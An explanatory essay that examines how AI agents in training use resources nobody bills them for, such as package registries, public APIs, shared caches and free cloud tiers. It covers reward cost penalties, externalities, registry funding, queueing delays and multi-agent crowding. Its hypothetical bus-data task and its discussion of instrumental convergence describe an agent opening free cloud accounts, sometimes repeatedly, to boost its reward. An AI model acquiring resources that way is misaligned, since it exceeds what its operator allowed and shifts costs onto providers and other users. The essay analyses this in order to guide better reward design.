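# AI agents and free services: when use that training does not charge for becomes acquisition at others' expense

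## Agents, rewards and costs that fall on others

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by using tools, running code or making web requests. It often uses resources that nobody bills it for, such as public repositories of ready-made software, open data services, trial accounts from cloud companies and storage shared by many jobs. Their cost falls partly on the operator, the company or person who trains or runs the agent and pays its ordinary bills, and partly on the providers, who run and fund the services the agent uses. Developers train agents with a numerical score called the reward. If the reward leaves out these costs, it can teach an agent to prefer whatever it can use without lowering its score.

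### One coding task and who pays for it

Suppose a city's transport office publishes the positions of its buses, and a program for predicting delays has stopped working. An operator turns the repair into a training task. The agent gets the broken code, an isolated computer and an instruction to bring the forecast error under a set limit. When it finishes, hidden tests check the result. The training environment (the tasks, tools, computers and scoring rules within which the agent learns) gives one point if the tests pass. It subtracts a little for each tool call and each token (a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes).

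The agent starts by installing the packages that the program needs, using one command that downloads several hundred megabytes from a public package registry. Next it needs a year of bus positions. The transport office's public API, an interface that answers requests from other programs, provides only one hour of data at a time, so the agent writes a short loop that sends 8,760 requests. Compiling the program would take twenty minutes, but an earlier job has left the compiled parts in the operator's shared cache, a store of recently used files that saves users from fetching or computing them again.

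The agent still has to fit several hundred versions of the forecasting model to find the best one, which would take its own computer nine hours. A cloud company offers a free tier, a limited allowance of a paid service that it gives away, usually once per person or project. The agent could open an account and run the whole computation there. Either way, the model gets fitted, the tests pass and the attempt earns its point.

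| Step | What the reward records | What the operator pays | What a third party pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | One tool call and the tokens of the install log | A minute of machine time | The registry's funders pay for storage and bandwidth |
| Fetching a year of bus data | One tool call, whether the loop sends 8 requests or 8,760 | Very little | The transport office pays for its servers, and other users may have to wait |
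| Reusing compiled files | Fewer tokens than a fresh build | Less machine time than a fresh build | Usually nothing, unless the agent's files push out files that another job needs |
| Fitting the models on the agent's own computer | A few tool calls | Nine hours of machine time | Nothing |
| Fitting the models on a free cloud account | A few tool calls, plus a few more to open the account | Nothing | The cloud company pays for the machine time |

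The figures are invented, but the mismatch in the second column is easy to reproduce with real tools, because a tool call is a poor measure of the work it sets off. In the last two rows, the current scoring gives the agent no reason to prefer the cloud account, since nine hours on the operator's machine takes the same few calls. But those nine hours are the largest item on the operator's bill, and an operator who wants to reduce the bill may well begin to deduct for machine time. Machine time then becomes a metered cost, meaning resource use that the environment measures and subtracts from the reward. The cloud account stays an uncharged resource, one that the agent can use without any deduction, whoever pays for it. A deduction meant to save the operator money would therefore push the agent towards spending the cloud company's money.

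### Rewards and cost penalties

Developers train such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, the environment scores the attempt, and a small change to the model's parameters makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this cycle for a commercial coding agent. The agent produces a group of different solutions to a problem, and Cursor adjusts the model according to their quality. When an attempt runs so long that the agent has to summarise its progress and continue from the summary, Cursor applies the final reward to everything the agent wrote along the way. Rewarding a whole attempt like this can reinforce steps that have no merit of their own. If an attempt at the bus task passes with the help of a free cloud account, training makes opening the account more likely along with the actual repair, unless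 there is a separate penalty for opening the account.

A cost penalty is a deduction from the reward for something the agent uses up. Cursor deducts for tokens, tool calls and turns (a turn is one round of acting and reading the response). The deduction follows a curve that flattens as the total grows, so an extra call reduces the reward more in a task that needs three calls than in one that needs three hundred. Cursor wanted the model to answer easy requests quickly and still work long on hard ones, and the agent did learn to be more efficient, for example by making several tool calls in parallel. The penalty counts only things that the operator can measure on its own side, and it leaves out load on outside servers. Cursor handles that load separately by sending all internet traffic from the training machines through a proxy that enforces rules on requests, "to limit any external impact".

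Developers have other reasons for such penalties besides speed. The model processes a tool's output again at every later turn, so one useless call makes all the following turns slower and more expensive, as *CARE-PO* (2026) explains. Outside services also charge fees. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, spent about $350 on searches over 50 training steps. Some rewards also favour surplus calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) scored an agent partly on how many of the expected tool calls it made, so extra calls could only help. It therefore added a penalty for calls above an allowance. On a task that needs four calls, the agent can make six without penalty.

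Rewarding an agent for searching less can have a large effect. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small question-answering agent with and without a bonus for leaving part of its search budget unused. On one set of questions that require several linked facts, the agent made about 4.4 searches per correct answer when trained without the bonus and about 2.9 when trained with it. It also answered slightly more questions correctly with the bonus, 37.5 per cent against 34.8.

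A heavy penalty early in training, before the agent has learned what a tool is good for, can teach it to avoid tools altogether, as *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes. In the *CARE-PO* experiments, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward collapsed partway through training towards making no tool calls. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep penalties low or grant allowances, and some tool use goes unpenalized by design.

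### External cost, and three meanings of "free"

An external cost, which economists call an externality, is an uncompensated cost that falls on someone other than the party who causes it. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who gave factory smoke as an example in 1920. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Pigou did not use the word "externality" and that economists still have no single agreed definition of it. The definitions share the idea that the third party gets no compensation and the market price does not reflect the cost.

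An agent acts for its operator, so it makes sense to count the two as one "party". A bill that reaches the operator but doesn't affect the agent's reward is then an internal cost that the reward leaves out, and the operator has good reason to fix the omission because the invoice arrives every month. The cloud company's nine hours of machine time are an external cost, and the operator gets no invoice that would prompt it to act. An external cost isn't necessarily a wrong, though. A registry that invites the public to download its packages has knowingly taken on the expense.

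The word "free" obscures all this because it can mean that the agent's reward doesn't go down, that the operator isn't billed, or that nobody bears a cost. A file already on the agent's own computer is free in all three senses, but other resources can be free in one sense and not another.

A reward can penalize an agent for using a service even when no outside provider charges for it. In the budget experiment, Sun and colleagues made each search reduce the reward available for a correct answer. An agent with a budget of five searches kept four fifths of one part of its efficiency bonus if it searched once, and one fifth if it searched four times. The searches ran on a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so no search company billed for them and the operator paid only for its own machines. The penalty was meant to prepare the agent for later use, when searches would cost money.

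In the reverse case, the operator pays for something the reward leaves out. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, rewarded an agent only for the accuracy of its answers and told it, "You can search as many times as you want." They estimated that a training run with about 64,000 searches would cost $586.70 if the queries went to Google through a commercial service. With a second language model standing in for the search engine, the same run needed between $17.70 and $70.80 of computing. The operator's expense thus varied more than thirtyfold depending on the arrangement, with no effect on how the agent's answers were scored.

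Finally, a resource can be free to both the agent and its operator and still cost someone else money. The package registry in the bus task is a clear example, because its funders pay for every download. One attempt adds almost nothing to their bill, but training takes a great many attempts. The run in *ZeroSearch* had 200 steps, each with 64 questions and five attempts per question, for a total of 64,000 attempts. A run of that size on the bus task would send the transport office about 560 million requests, unless the operator kept a copy of the data.

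Paying for a service does not rule out harm to others. Zhou and colleagues paid for their searches, but found that training sends calls in bursts that risk causing failures at the services receiving them. They counted this as a source of instability in their own training, but a failure would also affect the service's other customers. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that use people's online accounts on their behalf, accounts for such effects by subtracting a cost from the joint gains of user, agent and platform. This cost covers fraud risk, privacy leaks and system load, among other things. In the model, it shrinks as the agent's side invests more in reducing risk, but never reaches zero. The agent's side decides how much to invest, while part of the benefit goes to the platform and to third parties.

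### Why the missing charge matters to agents with any goal

An older argument in AI safety suggests that the concern goes beyond waste and misplaced bills. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, whatever their goals, unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency. His example in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, is a robot that only wants to play chess. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play more chess, and nothing in that goal makes it care whom it hurts to get them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists trade alongside manipulation and theft as ways for such a system to get what others hold. For the goal alone, these methods differ only in how well they work and what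 the agent gives up by using them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, would raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* used decision theory to test the thesis, supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. It found support for only part of it, including a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's present desires.

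Bostrom himself treats cost as a limit on the thesis, writing that agents that cannot acquire resources at low cost may often not find it worthwhile to gather more. He also gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue if there were "no relevant cost to the agent of doing so".

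The condition concerns cost to the agent, so a resource that training doesn't charge for meets it however much that resource costs other people. In the bus task, the agent could fit several hundred more models on a second free account, then a third, each time for a slightly better chance of passing the hidden tests. If training charged for machine time, the agent would do best to stop once another batch added less to its expected reward than the charge took away. Without a charge, it can gain from continuing as long as another batch adds anything. Time limits on attempts, the few tool calls needed to open an account, and cloud companies' efforts to stop people from collecting free accounts can still restrain it. Bostrom was also writing about a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons its way to its plans. A coding agent in training need not do that, but reinforcement learning can produce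 a similar tendency simply because attempts that used more of the uncharged resource scored better.

Not every unpaid download is suspect. Registries exist so that people can install packages, and an agent that refused to install them would be useless. But opening a string of free accounts, or keeping an account open after the tests have passed, leaving it available for other work, begins to look like acquisition, which means gaining control over a resource that lasts beyond the immediate use or can be turned to other ends. Three tests help distinguish mere convenience from gaining means at others' expense when an agent uses an uncharged resource. The first is loss, meaning whether anyone else ends up with less, or pays more, because of the use. The second is permission, which depends on what the provider has agreed to and on what terms. The third is lasting control, meaning what the agent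 or its operator still holds once the task is over.

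## What a free service costs and who pays for it

Whether anyone loses when an agent uses a free service depends partly on why the service is free. Somebody paid for everything the agent used in the bus task. The payers differ, and one more use can cost them anything from nothing to the full price of a machine.

### Why some services have no price

Some things have no price because copying them takes nothing away from anyone. Once a package is on the operator's own disk, a thousand agents can read it and its author is no worse off. The author spent time writing it, often unpaid, but that time does not increase with the number of people who use the finished copy. Winser (2025), in *Open Source Package Ecosystem*, a collection of data on registries, puts the share of open-source maintainers who work unpaid at 60 per cent. Nine hours on a cloud company's machine, by contrast, are rival, meaning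 that one party's use leaves less for others.

Obtaining the copy requires a computer to store and send it. At Wikipedia and many registries, donors pay for that computer. Some give money, and others give hosting or credits to spend with a cloud company.

Taxpayers fund the transport office's bus data. The office's budget is unlikely to grow when outsiders send more requests, so a sudden load takes resources from its other work or slows the service for everyone else.

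A cloud company's paying customers or its investors cover the expense of its free tier, which the company treats as marketing in the hope that some free users will later pay. An agent that opens an account for one computation and then abandons it uses up some of that marketing money with little prospect of a sale.

Other capacity is free only because nobody guarded it. A shared cache may have no limit per job, or a stranger's server may lack a password. The owner pays for the use and may not know it. A service can also be deliberately free for one purpose and merely unguarded for another. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, which funds security work in open-source software, described such a case on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Maven Central, the main public registry for Java, exists to distribute software, but some companies use it as a general file store, and others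 publish new builds there thousands of times a day. Publishing costs them nothing, so they have no financial reason to limit their use.

### Who keeps the package registries running

Developers downloaded packages 9.8 trillion times in 2025 from four large registries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*, which uses figures from Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central. *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint letter published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, puts the expected 2026 total for more than twenty registries at over 10 trillion downloads. These totals are reliable only as an order of magnitude. They are hard to reconcile because OpenSSF puts growth at 30 to 50 per cent a year, which would take the four large registries past 12 trillion on their own.

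Brian Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer, reported in *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons* that 1 per cent of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet, consumed 83 per cent of Maven Central's bandwidth. A later CNews report, *Репозитории открытого кода на грани выживания*, attributes a figure of 82 per cent to him. Fox traced many of these addresses to some of the world's largest companies. However, the number of addresses doesn't show how many organisations were responsible, because three quarters of the traffic came from customers of the biggest cloud companies, where many customers may share one address and one customer may use many.

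Donors pay for much of the delivery. PyPI, the Python registry, spends nothing on bandwidth because Fastly, a content delivery company, donates it, as Winser told the FOSDEM conference in *Package registry economics*. He estimates from collected data that the gift is worth more than $1.8 million a month, or about $21.6 million a year, nearly five times the 2023 revenue of the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. Winser made the charts with the AI model Claude, so the figures are best read as rough estimates. Donated credits can also run short. The Rust registry, crates.io, now sends its package index mainly through Fastly to save its Amazon credits, according to Help Net Security's *Rust package registry adds security tools and metrics to crates.io* (2026). Corporate owners pay for two other large registries. Microsoft's GitHub covers the cost of npm, the JavaScript registry, and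 Sonatype covers that of Maven Central.

Very small teams run the registries. At FOSDEM, Winser showed figures for one registry with seven people, two of whom received some pay while the rest volunteered. He put the total across all registries at 25 to 30 people. They restore lost accounts, fix faults and remove malicious packages, of which OpenSSF counted 1.8 million in the first months of 2026. Winser says donors already cover bandwidth, so it is not the main problem. Money for security is scarcer and comes largely from grants that may not be renewed. According to his data collection, no registry has been able to fund a round-the-clock team for security incidents, which would cost $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The people who install packages therefore bear part of the shortfall, because registries take longer to remove dangerous ones, with a median of 39 hours in his data.

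Charging for downloads would not easily close this gap. Heavy users would keep local copies, which would reduce the load on Fastly but bring the registries little income. Charging per package would fail because anyone may legally copy open-source software and subscribers could share an account. If registries charged publishers, they might set up inferior registries of their own. Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters* reviews these options and concludes that none is enough on its own.

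Large users have said they are willing to pay. In OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026), a statement of 16 September, the foundation's governing board called the present funding model unsustainable and said its members intend to take part in paid models "as enterprise customers". The signatories include GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*, and ITmedia counted twelve companies and organisations behind the statement. Some signatories already bear registry costs, so they would gain if others shared them. The statement is a declaration of intent rather than a payment. Winser has suggested that every company with revenue above a billion dollars pay $10,000 a year, which he reckons would raise $100 million.

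### How much of the load comes from agents

Much of the traffic comes from practices that predate AI agents. Software companies commonly use continuous integration (CI), in which a server rebuilds and tests a program whenever somebody changes it. If each build starts on an empty machine, it downloads every package again. In *Beyond IPs*, Fox asks heavy users to look for these repeated downloads and for parallel builds that download the same packages. In Sonatype's *Open Is Not Costless*, he also lists security scanners and tools that bypass local caches by default. He attributes much of the strain to "perfectly respectable organizations" whose normal operations waste downloads.

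The team that runs Rust's servers tried to estimate how much of their traffic is due to AI, in an account on an open-source site run by the monitoring company Datadog. The servers received 641 million requests on 5 June 2026, of which 2.27 million, about 0.35 per cent, came from software that identified itself as AI. The team guessed that the true share, including AI software that does not identify itself, was between 3 and 30 per cent. It put CI at roughly half the traffic to crates.io. These shares can overlap, since a change written by an agent may set off a CI build. Requests are also hard to attribute because a package installer sends much the same request whether a person or an agent typed the command.

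Such a wide range leaves little support for stronger claims. OpenSSF's September statement attributes the yearly growth in downloads mostly to coding agents but gives no measurement. Sonatype (2026) lists AI-driven demand, bot traffic and automated publishing without estimating each one's share of the load. Rapid growth is also not new. Fox told Open Source Security (2025) that Maven Central's download curve has the same steep shape every year, only bigger. Winser's data show PyPI's monthly downloads rising from about 500 million in 2015 to 83.6 billion in 2025, and coding agents were common only at the very end of that decade. Agents have probably added to the growth, but nobody has established by how much, and none of these estimates separates agents in training from agents working for customers.

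Repeated downloads make CI expensive for registries, and training can cause them too. Each attempt usually starts on a clean computer, so an operator without a local copy of the packages will download the same files every time. Keeping a copy would remove nearly all of that traffic.

### What one download costs

To get a rough average cost per download, we use the figures Winser assumed on the podcast, which were that a major registry needs $5 million a year now and will need $10 million in future. PyPI serves 83.6 billion downloads a month, or about one trillion a year. The market value of Fastly's gift to PyPI is more than twice Winser's upper figure, so that budget can't include it, and the table lists it separately.

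| Cost included | Per download | One agent run installing 200 packages | One million such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry budget of $5–10 million | 0.0005–0.001 cents | 0.1–0.2 cents | $1,000–2,000 |
| Donated delivery worth $21.6 million | 0.0022 cents | 0.43 cents | $4,300 |
| Both | 0.0027–0.0032 cents | 0.53–0.63 cents | $5,300–6,300 |

A registry with the same budget but only 125 billion downloads a year would spend eight times as much per download, not counting delivery. A run that installed 200 packages would then cost it between 0.8 and 1.6 cents, and a million such runs would cost between $8,000 and $16,000.

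The cost of delivery also depends on file size. PyPI sends out about 747 petabytes a year, so the average download is three quarters of a megabyte and delivery is worth roughly 3 cents per gigabyte. Packages for fitting statistical models can be far larger. Delivering the several hundred megabytes that the agent installs in the bus task would be worth about a cent, or about $640 over a training run of 64,000 attempts. That is close to the commercial search fees for a run of the same size in *ZeroSearch*, but nobody bills the operator for the packages.

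How much the registry saves when an agent skips one download depends on the marginal cost, the extra cost of serving one more request, rather than on an average like this. A security engineer's salary is the same on a busy day as on a quiet one, and a server with spare capacity can send another small file for almost nothing. The marginal cost of most downloads is therefore far below the average, and at PyPI, Fastly bears most of it. But marginal cost can jump when traffic reaches the limit of the available machines, because somebody then has to buy more or let users wait. A million downloads that would cost almost nothing on a quiet night may force an expansion at a peak. Publishing has a different marginal cost, because a person may need to examine the new package.

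This distinction casts doubt on one of Winser's claims. He said at FOSDEM that the cost per use of open-source software falls towards zero as more people use it, while the cost per use of a registry rises towards infinity. But by his own figures, bandwidth and labour per download both fell sharply between 2015 and 2025. PyPI's downloads grew about 167-fold and its bandwidth about twelvefold, while the staff of all registries together grew from about 10 to 25. His claim may still hold for security. In his data, malicious packages rose about 3,000-fold over the same period, from about 100 a year to about 300,000, far outpacing PyPI's downloads, though he gives no cost for dealing with each one. In any case, the total cost has grown faster than the staff.

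### When automated readers cost more than people

Wikipedia's traffic shows how much the cost of a request depends on the material requested. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for images, video and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. The increase came largely from bots collecting material to train AI models. Bots of all kinds accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the foundation's most expensive traffic.

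The difference comes from caching. People tend to read the same popular articles, so Wikimedia keeps copies of them in data centres near its readers and can serve them cheaply. A program that works through the whole site also requests pages that few people read. Those requests go to the core data centres and use more computing and network capacity. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and some users had slow connections for about an hour. The foundation found that bots had already been using much of the spare capacity it keeps for such surges.

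In October 2025 the foundation revised its figures after discovering that many apparent human visitors in May and June had been bots built to avoid detection. After it removed these bots from the count, human page views were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation attributed the decline partly to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text. Fewer human visits may mean fewer donors, so heavy automated use could reduce Wikimedia's income as well as raise its expenses. But the fall in visits does not show that donations fell.

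These figures mostly cover programs that copy text and images in bulk, so they are weak evidence about agents that look something up for a task. An agent that reads one popular article costs Wikimedia about as much as a person who reads it. The bus task's 8,760 requests are closer to the expensive pattern, because each is for a different hour and few of those hours are likely to be cached.

### How miners used up free computing

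Free computing is a clear example of a service whose provider loses something with every use, and people were exploiting it before agents could. Cryptocurrency miners run calculations in return for newly issued coins. Mining is normally profitable only if the coins are worth more than the electricity and machines cost, but a miner who gets the machines for free can profit even when the coins are worth less.

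In October 2022 the security company Sysdig described one such operation, which it named PurpleUrchin. Its operators used about 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, which all gave developers some free machine time. Sysdig estimated that each free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month. It calculated that, at such rates, providers would spend more than $100,000 for the miners to produce one coin of the currency Monero. A Monero coin was then worth about $150, so providers would have spent nearly $700 for every dollar the miners earned. The operators were mining less valuable currencies, so this ratio is only illustrative. In another 2022 report, on miners who broke into companies' paid cloud accounts, Sysdig estimated a bill of $430,000 for $8,100 of cryptocurrency, or $53 for each dollar earned.

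By January 2023, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had attributed more than 130,000 accounts at various cloud services to the PurpleUrchin group. At its busiest, in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute, using software to solve the picture puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. It also left bills unpaid at companies that charged after use.

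The miners' ratios show how little a use can be worth and still continue. Each account brought in only a few cents or dollars, but the operators kept going because the next one cost them almost nothing. The agent in the bus task is in much the same position if it keeps opening free accounts to get a slightly better model, and the miners' figures suggest that the provider's loss could be hundreds of times the benefit.

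Providers responded by restricting or ending their free services. In 2021 GitLab began asking new free users for a payment card before they could run automated builds, and Docker ended its free automated builds because of miners. Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022, citing fraud and abuse among its reasons. Part of the cost of mining fell on students and hobbyists who had never mined anything and now had to pay or move elsewhere.

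### What providers gain and what limits can do

Providers choose to offer these services, many for good commercial reasons. Sonatype sells Nexus Repository, which keeps local copies of packages, and recommended it to heavy users of Maven Central in the article that announced limits on those users. Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, names JFrog, Docker and Sonatype as companies that already earn money at the registry layer. He also argues that software with no conditions on its use tends to win out over software that has them. Elastic restricted the licence of its search software in 2021, Amazon started a rival version from the same code, and Elastic returned to an open-source licence in 2024. Registries face similar pressure because anyone can start a free rival at little expense, as Winser acknowledges. Charging nothing can therefore help a provider keep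 its users and publishers, as well as benefit them.

From this point of view, an agent that installs a package is using the registry for its intended purpose, and a provider that finds the load too heavy can restrict it. Sonatype already does this. According to its *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*, the first blocks on heavy users are short, and blocks for repeated overuse can last up to 30 days. A reader of the Linux news site LWN (2025) expected limits to solve the problem because developers would quickly set up local copies. He wrote that when Docker's registry introduced limits, his own team fixed its setup after the first failure. This is one case, but it fits the economics, since a failed build gives the operator its own reason to reduce its downloads.

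This objection is strong for ordinary downloads, because the marginal cost is tiny, the provider expects the use, and a limit can stop the excess. It is weaker where the provider can't tell one user from another. Fox considers limits necessary but not enough, because without other incentives people only learn where the boundary is. Limits can also block the wrong people. Companies, cloud services and build systems often send traffic from many users through one address, and Sonatype warns that such an address can exceed the limit even when each user's own requests are reasonable. If an operator's training run sends its downloads through a shared address, the resulting block also affects strangers, who may have no way to find out why.

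## Crowding on shared machines and caches

A request that barely slows other users at night can delay many of them in the morning, when the server is busy. Nobody is billed for this delay, so an agent's reward can omit it even when the operator deducts all of its own expenses.

### How one more request delays the others

Suppose the transport office's server can handle an average of *m* requests per second and receives an average of *a* requests per second. In the simplest model of a queue, each request spends an average of 1/(*m* − *a*) seconds waiting and being served. With *m* = 100 and *a* = 50, that is 20 milliseconds. If the agent's loop adds 5 requests per second, the average rises to about 22 milliseconds. If the server is already receiving 90 requests per second, the same 5 raise the average from 100 to 200 milliseconds.

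A request takes 1/(m − a) seconds on average. The derivative of this time with respect to a is 1/(m − a)², so one more request a second lengthens the average by about that much. Since a other requests arrive each second, the added request delays them by a total of about a/(m − a)². Dividing this delay by the request's own time gives a/(m − a), the ratio of used capacity to spare capacity.

| Requests a second, out of a possible 100 | Own time of one more request | Delay it causes to all others together |
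|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 95 | 0.2 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

At 5 requests a second, the loop in the bus task needs 29 minutes to send its 8,760 requests. It adds a little over three minutes to other users' total waiting time if they send 50 requests a second, and more than four hours if they send 90. The longer delay is spread over about 158,000 requests, each a tenth of a second slower, so perhaps no passenger notices. The agent's reward is the same in both cases. Penalizing the agent for its own waiting time would not correct this, because at 90 requests a second its own wait is only a tenth of the total time that one more request adds.

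The model assumes a single server that takes requests in order of arrival, and users who never give up. Requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and the time needed to serve them follows an exponential distribution. The formula gives a long-run average and holds only while a is smaller than m. Otherwise the queue keeps growing. Real services usually run on many machines, which keeps delays short until the load is closer to the limit, and they turn requests away when they are full. Bursts of traffic make delays worse than the formula predicts. The figures in the table therefore don't carry over to any particular service, though delays in most queues rise steeply near full capacity.

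### What a shared cache gives and takes away

With a shared cache, one user's work can save time for the next. Suppose an operator's cache has room for 100 compiled files, and every job needs the same 80 files in the same order. Compiling a file takes 15 seconds. The first job spends 20 minutes compiling, and later jobs spend almost no time on it. The reward also leaves out this benefit to others, so the first agent gets no credit for the time it saves them.

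A full cache must drop an old file to store a new one, and many caches drop the file that has gone unused the longest. Suppose that between two jobs an agent tries out variants of its program and stores files that nobody will need again. Twenty of these fit in the spare room and do no harm. The twenty-first pushes out the first of the 80 common files. The next job has to compile that file again, and storing it pushes out the second file, which the job needs next. This repeats for all 80 files, so a single surplus file delays the next job by 20 minutes.

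The loss would usually be more gradual if jobs read the files in varying order. Operators can also prevent it by giving each job its own share of the cache, or by storing a file only on its second request. If the cache belongs to a cloud company rather than to the operator, the next job may belong to another customer.

### Tenants on the same machine

Cloud companies divide large machines among separate customers or jobs, so agents' tools compete for processor time, memory, disk and network. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, measured this competition on one rented machine with 24 virtual processors. They recorded the language model's outputs once and replayed them, so that differences in its answers could not affect the timing. When they raised the rate of new tasks from one every two seconds to six a second, questions that required searching a large local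 index of Wikipedia passages took 13.1 times as long on average. Software repairs from SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, took 2.4 times as long. Tasks from one web-search benchmark took only 4 per cent longer.

The index searches used all the processors at one task a second. The disk limited another set of programming tasks and was close to its maximum writing speed even at the lowest rate. The web-search tasks spent much of their time waiting for outside services, which used little of the local machine's capacity. The 4 per cent figure does not measure crowding at those outside services, which presumably had to answer twelve times as many requests a second.

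Faster agents can also crowd each other more. When Choi and colleagues gave the repair tasks' tools two processor cores and made the model respond three times more slowly, the tools hit their processor limit in 41 per cent of scheduling periods instead of 78 per cent, because they ran at the same time less often. When tools had to wait so that no more ran at once than there were cores, the index searches finished about three times sooner on average, but the software repairs took nearly three times as long.

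A shortage of memory can be worse than a shortage of processor time, because the operating system may kill a program instead of slowing it down. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded the coding agent Claude Code working on 144 software tasks. Between tool calls the agent used about 185 megabytes, but in the most demanding task it peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times that task's average. Such peaks lasted a second or two. If a machine with 128 gigabytes reserves enough memory for each agent's peak, it can hold only 32 to 64 such agents. Between peaks, 64 agents use about 12 gigabytes, so more than 90 per cent of the memory looks idle much of the time.

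That idle memory is a reserve that would let about thirty of the 64 agents reach a four-gigabyte peak at the same moment. If another tenant took 60 gigabytes because nobody seemed to be using them, only about fourteen could. More than fourteen agents will seldom peak together, so the tenant might use the memory for weeks without harming anyone before the system kills another user's program. This kind of loss is easy to miss because it is a small chance of serious harm and leaves no trace on most days. At Wikimedia, bots had used up much of a similar reserve before people rushed to watch the Carter debate.

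Zheng and colleagues also replayed the memory use of three agents that together needed 1,233 megabytes on a system limited to 1,100. Without any control, the system killed one agent, which in a live run would destroy its work so far. When the researchers' prototype slowed the two lower-priority agents instead, all three finished. The test was small and used recordings played at fifty times normal speed, but it suggests that a provider can reduce the harm by deciding in advance who has to wait. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the costs of such systems, lists congestion among tenants as an externality of large agent ecosystems.

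### Why agents crowd a service differently from people

Somebody who looks up bus times sends a few requests and then stops to read the answers. A training run can start hundreds of copies of an agent at once, and a run as large as the one in *ZeroSearch* could have 320 copies working at every step. If each copy sent the transport office 5 requests a second, the server would receive 1,600 a second when it can handle only 100. Even in the quiet hour, when one copy did almost no harm, ten copies would use up all the spare capacity.

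Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice in the same situation. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives the formula for the effect on demand. If N agents each send a request with probability p, independently of one another, the variance of the total is Np(1 − p). If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large. For example, if 100 agents each have an even chance of sending a request to a service that can handle 60, and they choose independently, demand exceeds the limit about 2 per cent of the time. A correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance nearly eleven times as large, and demand exceeds the limit roughly a quarter of the time, even though the average is still 50 requests.

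Automatic retries add to the load. If a server is receiving 90 requests a second and users' software resends one in ten of them, the rate rises to 99. In the queue model, the average time per request then rises from a tenth of a second to a full second, which may set off more retries.

Retries can also come in waves. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 language-model agents each had one job and chose between two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs a round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 first chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups, and each took four rounds to finish jobs that it could have finished in two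 by dividing them well between the servers. When the researchers hid the request totals, most rejected agents tried A again and the jobs finished sooner. Engineers commonly break up such waves by adding a random delay before each retry.

### Experiments with agents that share limited capacity

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "competitive resource overreach" for cases where each agent's demand is reasonable on its own but the total exceeds what the system can supply, even though a workable division exists. Researchers have mostly studied this in stylised games with fixed rules and two or three choices. The results show how language models respond to such situations, but they do not measure what happens on real registries, clouds or public APIs.

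In the smallest game that Mori and Johnson ran, three agents decided in each round whether to request a resource that could serve only one of them. An agent gained a point if it requested when there was room or held back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. If each agent requested at random one time in three, so that average demand matched capacity, the resource would overload in 26 per cent of rounds. Groups of agents told to be cautious overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds. The figure was 70 per cent for agents told to do the opposite of what most would do, 81 per cent for those told to expect recent patterns to continue, and 89 per cent for those told to be optimistic.

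Mori and Johnson attribute much of the overload to similar reasoning among the agents, but frequent requests alone could explain the highest figure. Three agents that each requested independently in 80 per cent of rounds would overload the resource in about 90 per cent of them. The scoring also rewards requesting more often than the random baseline does, since the group earns the most points when each agent requests half the time, which causes overload in half of all rounds. In a version with four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that more capable agents crowd more.

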